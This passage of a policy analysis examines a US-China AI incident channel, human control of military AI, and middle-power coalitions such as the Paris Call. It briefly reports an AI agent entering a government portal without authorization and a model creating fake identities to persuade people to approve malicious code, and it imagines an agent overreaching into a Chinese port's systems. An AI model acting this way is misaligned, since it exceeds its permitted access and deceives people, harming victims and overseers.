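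Washington's position changed less than it appears. Kratsios had rejected international bodies with authority over AI, and Trump repeated that view in Shenzhen. An administration can oppose global governance and still want an incident channel, because such a channel gives no one authority over American companies.

However, something changed between February and September, and the hacking ability of new models is a likely cause. Casper and Mindermann reported that newer models were finding far more flaws in critical software. In June, Trump's executive order set up early government access to models, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal without authorization. In August, the public learned that an Anthropic model had created fake identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

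Such a model can hurt the United States whichever country is ahead, so warnings from a rival are more valuable. Bessent has also accused people of using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, but he concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead.

Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, before either accident became public, so the accidents probably do not explain that agreement. They more plausibly explain why the general plan to talk had become a plan for an incident channel by September. This is an inference from the timing, because the White House gave no reason in its passage on AI.

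Public alarm added pressure that month. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tesla called for stricter regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that such regulation would require cooperation with China, but insisted that China must not become the dominant AI power. Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. A channel for talks let both leaders respond to the alarm without accepting the companies' case for slower development.

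Trade diplomacy also mattered. The leaders wanted results from a state visit that also produced a tariff deal worth $30 billion, and an AI channel was easy to promise. If that was the main motive, the two governments would have little reason to finish setting up the channel after the visit. Their silence since September is consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary delay.

### What an incident channel needs

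A communication channel is useful because an AI accident can look like an attack. Suppose the United States and China have an agreement that each will abandon for good if the other appears to cheat. If an accident has a 5 percent chance each month of looking like cheating, the agreement will last 20 months on average, even if neither side cheats. If officials can use the channel to clear up four of every five such cases, the monthly chance falls to 1 percent and the average rises to 100 months.

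To warn each other about AI incidents, the two governments first need to agree on what counts as one. The definition could include an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers, a model that escapes its developer's control, the theft of a dangerous model's parameters, or criminals who use a model to attack a hospital. It could hardly include deliberate spying, because neither government would report its own. The channel would therefore cover accidents and misuse by third parties, and every warning would imply that the government sending it was not responsible.

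They also need a threshold for deciding which incidents are serious enough to report. If it were low, officials would send each other too many reports of minor incidents, while a high one, such as $100 million in damage, would delay warnings until somebody had added up the losses. Officials could act sooner if the threshold were something an operator can observe at once, such as that an agent has entered networks in the other country and nobody has confirmed that it has stopped.

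Someone has to answer at any hour, and Bessent and He could not do this job. The staff need to speak English and Chinese, know enough about the technology to understand a log of an agent's actions, and have the developers' phone numbers. They must also be allowed to send a first warning without a president's approval.

The two governments now find it harder to verify that a message came from the other because AI can imitate an official's voice and writing. A forged warning could frighten a government into disconnecting its country's banks. The two sides could exchange encryption keys in person and confirm each serious message through a second route, such as an embassy.

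The government that receives a warning could promise to acknowledge it within 30 minutes and to send what it knows within six hours, even if it knows nothing yet. It need not promise to explain what happened. Without a promise to reply, the sender cannot tell whether the other government is silent because it is at fault, because it is confused, or because nobody was there to read the warning.

Finally, both sides need protection against misuse of the warnings. A government could send a false one to disguise an attack, or ask questions to learn how the other defends its networks. The receiver could publish an honest warning to embarrass the sender, or cite it to justify sanctions. The governments could agree to keep warnings confidential and not to treat them as admissions of legal responsibility.

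### The precedents of 1963 and 1972

Journalists have compared the channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two leaders' messages took hours to deliver and decode. The following June, American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum on a direct link for emergencies, with a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side supplied coding tapes through its embassy and wrote in its own language. Written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of a mistranslated remark.

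The memorandum did not define an emergency, so the leaders decided when to use the link. They used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, when American warships moved toward Syria and President Lyndon Johnson explained their purpose to Moscow. Leaders could make that decision because they knew where their own fleets were, but in an AI accident the president may know less than an engineer at a private company.

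The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972 because their ships had been shadowing, blocking and sometimes hitting each other. The navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, not to aim weapons at passing ships in mock attacks, and to use a shared set of signals. They reported collisions and other incidents through naval attachés posted at each embassy, and met every year to review the cases. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't end.

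| Need | 1963 hotline | 1972 agreement | US-China AI channel, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an incident | None | Collisions, damage and other incidents between the two navies | None made public |
| Threshold | An emergency, as leaders judge it | Any such incident | None made public |
| Contacts | Operators on duty at both ends | Naval attachés | None named |
| Authentication | A dedicated line and coding tapes | Officers who know each other | None made public |
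| Reply | Prompt delivery to the leader, with no duty to answer | Yearly meeting on past cases | None made public |
| Protection against misuse | None | Navies discuss cases in private | None made public |

The naval agreement is a better model than the hotline for nearly everything except the equipment. Sailors wrote its rules for problems they understood, at a level where a complaint did not become a crisis between presidents. The AI equivalent would be an annual private meeting where people who test models and respond to hacking go through a list of the year's incidents. But navies obey their governments, whereas most AI agents belong to companies and their customers, so each government would first have to make sure that it hears about accidents in its own country.

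A lesser-known 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the closest precedent for deciding when to use an AI channel. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Officials could apply that rule before they knew the cause, and an AI channel needs a rule that works the same way.

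### A hypothetical accident

Suppose a company in Ohio tells an AI agent, built on a closed American model, to check its suppliers' security. The agent follows a connection from one supplier into the computers of a container port in Ningbo, China. While trying to gain wider access, it corrupts the records used to direct the cranes, which shuts down the port. Chinese engineers find that the intruder used rented servers in Singapore and an unreported software flaw, which looks to them like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

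Washington may know nothing about it. The Ohio company thinks its agent is still checking suppliers, and the developer has the records but hasn't looked at them. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A port stoppage that hurts nobody might not count as a critical safety incident. The first message would therefore probably be a question from Beijing rather than a warning, and the channel has to allow for that.

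Once American officials have found the developer, it can suspend the account and reconstruct what the agent did. The officials could then tell Beijing when the agent started, when it stopped, which servers it used and which other Chinese systems it entered. They would not need to name the company or describe the model. The list of other systems is the most persuasive part, because a real attacker would not want to give up access that the victim had not yet discovered.

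The flaw itself is harder to share. The port needs to know about it to fix it, but American ports may run the same software. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required suppliers of network products to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence services then exploit them. Washington might tell the port only which service to switch off until the software maker has a fix ready.

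An explanation from Washington can change Beijing's estimate of whether an incident was a deliberate attack. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent. It thinks Washington would give an explanation 80 percent of the time after an accident and invent one 20 percent of the time after an attack. If an explanation arrives, Beijing's estimate falls to about 10 percent (0.06 divided by 0.62). If none arrives, it rises to about 63 percent (0.24 divided by 0.38). If Beijing thinks an explanation is equally likely in both cases, its estimate stays at 30 percent.

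If the United States and China have a channel but nobody is on duty to answer it, either side may take the other's silence as a sign of guilt. Silence means little without a channel, so an unstaffed one could be worse than none.

If the countries were reversed, someone could download a Chinese open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it from a third country to shut down hospital computers in Texas. Beijing would have no account to suspend and no records to share, and could truthfully report only that it did not know who did it. A channel works best when a company runs the model on its own servers, as the leading American developers do. It helps less with open-weight models, which are China's main strength, so Washington would probably have more to disclose than Beijing.

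### A first step or a cover for racing

Much of the skeptics' case concerns details the governments have not made public. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. As of November 17, public statements still did not identify its staff or say what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments may have settled some of this in private, and they would have good reason to keep the technical details secret. They would have less reason to hide which offices are responsible, since companies would need to know whom to call.

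China's record with military hotlines also supports the skeptics. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Chinese officers have long worried that reliable crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

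An AI channel might do better, because Beijing would often be the one that needed an answer, as in the Ningbo case. A call about a balloon or a spy plane mainly helped Washington. Still, Beijing could close the channel in a dispute over Taiwan, and the two countries' earlier cybercrime hotline is a discouraging precedent. President Barack Obama and Xi agreed on it in 2015 to handle problems with investigations, but the talks around it lapsed as relations worsened.

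Others suspect that the talks serve as cover for racing. Bessent praises the dialogue and in the same interviews urges American laboratories to stay ahead. American critics suspect Beijing of the same thing. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe an "AI governance" offensive by Chinese diplomats that threatens American leadership in technology. Some Chinese commentators are suspicious of Washington. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology.

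The talks have not slowed either country's companies, so they would be harmful as an excuse for inaction only if they replaced something stronger. Neither government offered anything stronger in September, when Trump ruled out guardrails and Xi did not name any limits. The risk would become more serious if either government later cited the talks as a reason to reject a proposal for real limits.

Supporters of the talks make a modest case for them. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington has a security interest in cooperating on safety even if it does not trust China, share its frontier models or slow down. Thorbecke would count the talks as a success if each side could see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither uses suspicion as an excuse for recklessness. Both arguments start from the premise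 that the race will continue. They are persuasive about accidents, where the two countries' interests largely coincide, but offer little to someone whose main fear is the speed of development.

Chinese supporters include Xiao Qian, who had earlier made proposals similar to the September agreement. Beijing has also endorsed the dialogue, with a spokesperson saying China was willing to continue exchanges through it, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese industry may have its own reasons to want progress. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese AI companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

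A channel is worth having, as its supporters argue, but the skeptics are right that there is no public evidence of a working one. In 1963, American and Soviet engineers had the hotline running ten weeks after diplomats signed the memorandum. By December 5, 2026, ten weeks had passed since the September announcement. The comparison is a little unfair because the 1963 memorandum already specified the equipment and followed months of negotiation. But the equipment is now the easy part, and Washington and Beijing could each name an office and send a test message every week while they argue about definitions.

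## Human control of weapons

The United States and China have come closer to agreeing on human control of weapons than on any limit for civilian AI. Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and Bessent reported a broader understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026. But "human control" can refer to several different commitments, and a state can break one of them while still keeping others.

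### Three commitments

The narrowest commitment is that only people decide to use nuclear weapons. A far more demanding one is that a person approves each lethal strike, including strikes by small drones. Governments also promise that people will remain responsible for military AI in general, which means that commanders understand their systems, use them lawfully and answer for the harm those systems cause.

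Suppose an officer releases 50 drones over a stretch of road for an hour, with orders to destroy any tank they find. The drones select and attack targets without human approval. The officer has checked that civilians don't use the road, knows how the drones behave and is accountable for mistakes. This is consistent with a government promise to keep a person responsible for attacks, but it breaks any promise that a person will approve each strike.

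In another army, an officer approves every strike on a list that an AI system produces, but has ten seconds for each and cannot see why the system chose it. If a wrong target got onto the list, nobody could explain how it got there. Neither army has used nuclear weapons, so both governments could truthfully say they had kept the nuclear promise.

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons systems as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The drones on the road fit that definition, but the targeting list doesn't. The Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, is more like the list than the drones. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, distinguishes such targeting systems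 from those that recommend courses of action to commanders.

Governments also disagree about how much control is enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can allow a weapon to choose its own targets. Turkey told a UN meeting in September 2026 that references to control should not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to a UN transcript. Under Turkey's interpretation, the drones on the road might be acceptable.

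### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China's account included the same commitment. The leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar pledge in 2022, so the main novelty was China's commitment.

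The statement is not a treaty, and it provides no way to check compliance. It also covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the president would have kept the promise.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on November 20, 2026, the day after the leaders met. His statements, as quoted by AsiaOne, differ in scope. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover even the use of a single drone. In the same sentence he said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

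The understanding's scope depends on the word "major," which is vague. A nuclear launch or an invasion is clearly major, but a drone attack on one truck probably isn't. Under the narrower versions, a general could order an offensive and leave every strike in it to machines. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves an attack or one who only watches it on a screen. The understanding therefore probably covers nuclear use, although Bessent did not mention it, and requires little for ordinary strikes.

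Neither government has published a text of the understanding, and China's account of the meeting mentions no agreement on weapons. The understanding is weaker in this respect than the 2024 statement, which both governments put in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out a week later that neither side had explained how it would work. The promise was oral and only the US treasury secretary has described it, so officers in either army have nothing to follow. Trump and Xi could easily improve on it in Miami in December if each government published the same sentence.

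### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

Larger groups of states have written principles for military AI in general. The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the summits are open to every state except Russia, which the organizers did not invite because of its invasion of Ukraine.

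| Summit | States that endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | Declined | Declined |

All three texts were voluntary. The Seoul text called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which would include the systems that warn a leader of an attack. China declined to endorse it, then made the narrower promise with Biden two months later. Beijing may have had other objections to the Seoul text, but the sequence suggests that a promise about the final decision is easier to obtain than one about the systems that inform it.

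The American and Chinese refusals in A Coruña probably made other governments hesitate, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Israel was also among the military powers that refused. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because each feared that if it limited its own forces, a less scrupulous enemy would not do the same. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

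The United States also issued its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, governments should review weapons for legality, test them, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. An early version included the same broad promise on nuclear weapons as the Seoul text, but American officials removed that promise before the final version came out in November 2023. Just Security reports that Washington has since suspended its work on the declaration.

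### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted on three resolutions that roughly match the three commitments. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the results.

| Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Not among those against |
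| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | For |

The nuclear resolution had the least support. The United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed it, although three of them had promised in 2022 to leave nuclear decisions to people. The resolution went further than that promise and called for human control and oversight of the entire command and communications system.

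The resolution on military AI in general did little more than arrange a meeting. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but this time its delegation objected that the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

The United States then did not attend the meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Most states there wanted a permanent UN forum on military AI. China supported the idea and criticized Washington for weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia attended but opposed any binding measure. It said it would accept a dialogue that included all the major powers and worked by consensus, a rule that would let Moscow or Washington block any result.

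Washington's position on autonomous weapons changed as well. The Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on them in 2023, approving a resolution by 164 to 5, with Russia and India among those opposed, according to the United Nations. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a follow-up resolution in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The United States joined the opponents in 2025. China abstained in all three votes.

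### The treaty talks in Geneva

Detailed negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Diplomats have discussed these weapons there for more than a decade, and since 2016 they have had a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording lets the degree of control vary with the situation. A weapon might need close supervision in a city and hardly any on the open sea. The draft would also bar states from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures.

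The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreed text as a definition of the weapons and a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. Turkey immediately stated for the record that the work should not lead to a binding instrument.

Governments had to decide on the next step at a review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the EU, so delegates met informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five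 more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Several American allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil and other supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

On November 21, negotiators announced that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide later whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward", and it goes beyond the group's earlier task of listing elements for a possible text. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to Associated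 Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Guterres had urged the conference to move toward a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Three days after the conference ended, he repeated his call for urgent negotiations at the Security Council, where Russia and the United States are permanent members. In that speech he asked for all three commitments. He said that people alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that people must control life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. He also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

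### Whether this is the easiest ground for rivals

The case for starting with weapons is that both powers fear an accidental war, including one started by a machine, and would give up little by promising human control, since no company has to delay a product. Bessent made a similar point when he said the Shenzhen understanding had nothing to do with competition. Biden and Xi also agreed on nuclear weapons when their officials had held only one session on AI.

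The fear of handing weapons decisions to machines is reasonable. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. An automatic system might have treated the report as genuine.

Verification matters less for a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons than it would for a limit on AI development. The United States has missile submarines that could survive a first strike, and China has submarines and mobile launchers, so neither leader needs a machine to launch within seconds. Each country would probably keep people in charge even if it suspected the other of cheating. For the same reason, the promise changes little, except that it reassures each side about the other and gives officials something to cite against a plan to automate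 launches.

A country that expects to lose its leaders in a surprise attack has more reason to automate nuclear launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on a launch order if the leadership was dead, although a small crew still had to act. China or Russia might want something similar if American weapons became good enough at finding submarines and mobile launchers.

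Human approval of each strike is much harder to promise, because breaking the promise can win battles. A drone that needs approval depends on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. One that picks its own targets can keep fighting without the link. It can also react faster than a person, which matters most when the enemy's weapons can too. Brekelmans's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma therefore fits strikes well. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before Bessent reported the Shenzhen understanding. The command is compatible with the understanding only if the understanding excludes most strikes.

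Cheating would also be hard to detect. A software setting can determine whether a drone needs human approval to fire, and the drone looks the same either way. Swissinfo reports that in 2026 the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon, although activists say armies have done so in a few cases. If neutral observers cannot tell after an attack, a rival will have great difficulty telling beforehand. Records of who approved each strike would help, but armies are unlikely to show them to an enemy.

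Even an honest government can lose control in practice when its officers depend on AI advice. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and is wrong about 100 of them. Officers with time to check might catch 80 of the errors, leaving 20 mistaken strikes. Officers in a hurry might catch only 10, leaving 90. Both groups would comply with a rule that requires only an officer's approval for each strike. Many participants at the June meeting in Geneva worried that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgment.

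Rivals might have more success limiting where autonomous weapons can go. The United States and China could agree, for example, to keep all armed drones several kilometers away from each other's warships. The rule would have to include drones with human operators, because neither country could see whether an operator was in control. Radar could show whether a drone had come too close, and both navies already have experience with rules about safe distances at sea.

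## Coalitions that go ahead without Washington or Beijing

Middle powers, states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China, have begun writing rules for frontier AI without waiting for either. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Davos forum in January 2026 that such countries should not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the two big powers and the giant cloud companies. Bloomberg's *Carney's Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026) found the same worry in government strategies on three continents. By September Carney was working with the leaders of Norway and France. When Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre texted him a plan to regulate AI, Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in", according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create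 AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026).

These leaders reason that their countries share the dangers of frontier AI but cannot influence its development alone. Together they control things that American and Chinese developers need, so they can set conditions now and let others join later. The argument depends mostly on whether the countries could withhold those things.

### Three ways to act first

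The mildest proposal would require common tests of any model sold in members' markets. On September 21, 2026, Støre and Finland's leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

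The signatories did not propose a penalty. Macron's suggestion that companies accept certain principles before selling in a market would create one. But rules about sales do not apply to a model its developer uses only internally, even if it is the company's most dangerous.

A more expensive proposal is for middle powers to build their own frontier models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, proposes that "AI bridge powers" pool computing power, researchers and data. A joint laboratory would give its members models that they could inspect and still use if they lost access to foreign ones.

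The members would have few chips. The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the blueprint puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5 percent, about half of the 10 percent located outside the United States and China. If four American developers shared the American total equally, each would have almost 19 percent, nearly twice as much as all these other countries combined. China's developers have stayed within months of the frontier with 15 percent, which makes the plan more plausible. But the laboratory would also have to build better models than the open-weight ones its members can already download for free.

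Forethought, a research organization, advises middle powers against trying to catch up with the United States in advanced AI, because doing so seems very hard. *The Closing Window* (2026) also warns that if more places develop advanced AI, more governments will have to agree before anyone can limit it. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan suggest a smaller effort in which middle powers build shared public systems for problems where good data and technology already exist and each participant gains more from cooperating than it gives up.

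Under the most confrontational proposal, middle powers would promise not to build superintelligence and would put pressure on anyone who tried, including the United States and China. Supporters think a small country loses either way, because an uncontrolled system could kill its people and a controlled one would leave it powerless against the owner. Countries that could not build such a system anyway would give up little by making the promise. Applying the pressure would require much greater sacrifices, and Washington could break the joint effort by dealing with members separately, offering one lower tariffs and threatening to cut off another's supply of American chips. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but only if members feared them more than they feared Washington.

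### What middle powers could withhold

**Chipmaking tools** give middle powers their greatest leverage over AI developers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, though it depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Japan makes other essential tools and chemicals. If these countries stopped deliveries, existing factories would keep running for a while but would eventually need spare parts and visits from ASML's engineers.

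The Dutch could not do this safely alone. ASML makes important parts of its light sources in San Diego, so Washington could halt the company's production. China can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports of Nexperia's chips from China, car factories ran short of parts, and The Hague suspended its order within two months.

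**Market size** matters most for the EU, which has about 450 million people. A developer that earned 5 percent of its revenue in a coalition's countries would probably pay for a test that cost 1 percent of revenue. It would not delay a worldwide release by a month, which could cost about 8 percent of a year's sales. Instead, it would release the model a month late in the coalition's countries and on time elsewhere. If the coalition supplied 25 percent of its revenue, the developer might delay the release worldwide.

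Retaliation is a serious risk here too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In June 2026 Washington briefly banned foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, less than two weeks after the company had offered one of them, Mythos, to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

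Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium." A country can refuse an untested model and use another when the premium is small, but refusal hurts its own companies and hospitals when the premium is large. Market pressure is therefore weakest when the leading models are furthest ahead, which is probably also when a coalition would most want to test them.

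**Energy** is plentiful in Norway, Canada and the Gulf, and data centers need a great deal of it. A government has the most influence before construction, when it can make inspections a condition of the permit. Afterward, the developer has committed its money, but so have local investors, and the chips still depend on American licenses. The Gulf states also rely on American forces for their defense. Many places have electricity to sell, so a developer that dislikes one country's conditions can usually go to another.

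**Capital** gives some countries similarly limited leverage. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns small stakes in most of the world's large listed companies, and funds from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have invested in American AI developers. The funds could attach safety conditions to new investments. But small shareholders cannot force a company to accept a test, other investors can replace them, and Washington could freeze their US assets.

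**Talent** is harder to count and control. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* puts a majority of the world's top AI researchers outside the United States and China, while Winter-Levy and colleagues write that those two countries have a large share. Both can be true, since a large share can be less than half. Either way, governments cannot order researchers to stop working for American companies, which can offer more money and chips. Google DeepMind employs many of its researchers in London, but that does not give Britain control of its models.

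The political obstacle is that the countries with these assets have less reason to use them than some others do. The Netherlands would bear most of the cost of a ban on lithography exports, while Kenya or Moldova would get the same protection at almost no cost. A coalition would need to compensate the members it asked to act, but none of the September signatories' three demands covers compensation.

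Some writers propose using the same assets to bargain for access instead of restraint. Chatham House recommends that middle powers specialize until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain, and Forethought lists factories, robots and batteries as well as chips. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks Europe could combine its industrial data and skills with American models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that this would deepen Europe's dependence on the same companies. She has a point about bargaining power, since Washington would gain the power to cut off the models that factories run on. The columnist Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic about the whole project in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), where he describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent and expects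 AI to make them more so.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On November 9, 2026, Macron hosted the first attempt to bring companies into such a coalition. Six countries signed the Paris Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Canadian prime minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society groups and invites more endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and left out Sakana AI without explanation.

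Five of the original six countries had also signed the September call. The two texts differ most in the provisions that would have required the companies to act.

| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Mandatory tests before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
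| Incident alerts | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents |
| New institution | UN members explore one that could set standards and enable verification | Signatories explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Shutdown | Nothing specific | Developers build in ways to shut down models they control, including during training |

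The shutdown promise is the most useful of these because it covers unreleased models. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration" (altering an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses requests) but did not promise to prevent it.

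On paper, the Paris Call contains one strict commitment, to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, with independent evaluation. This would mean a lot in a country with demanding standards, but the main national authority for Anthropic and OpenAI is the US federal government, which relies on voluntary testing. The wording on enforcement also varies, as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include verification among the urgent tasks but the Canadian text does not.

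The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). No Chinese company is on either list. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The complaint is fair, because the text sets no deadline for the testing framework or the repository and no common level of risk at which a developer must stop. A company could sign it, decide that outside testing was not appropriate for its next model, and still comply.

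Newman (2026) argues in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* that private firms, not states, are writing the rules of the AI era. The softer Paris wording is consistent with that. But two of the three leading American developers have now made promises to foreign governments that the US government declined to join, and those foreign governments can ask the companies in a year what they have done.

### Coalitions that cross alliance lines

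The September call has the more diverse membership. Eleven of its 20 signatories are NATO members, and the others are Australia, Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had joined China's WAICO only two months earlier, but they still called for mandatory tests that would apply to Chinese companies too. France, Britain, Japan and India had not signed when Stanciuc described the signatories in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). So far the group has published little beyond the text of the call.

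Singapore has done more practical work than any other government outside the traditional alliances. It hosted the talks behind the Singapore Consensus, and in late 2024 it organized an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Japan and Vietnam, tested four language models for cultural bias. The subject was fairly uncontroversial, but Chinese and Japanese testers used a common method, which has never happened in the official testing network because China is not a member.

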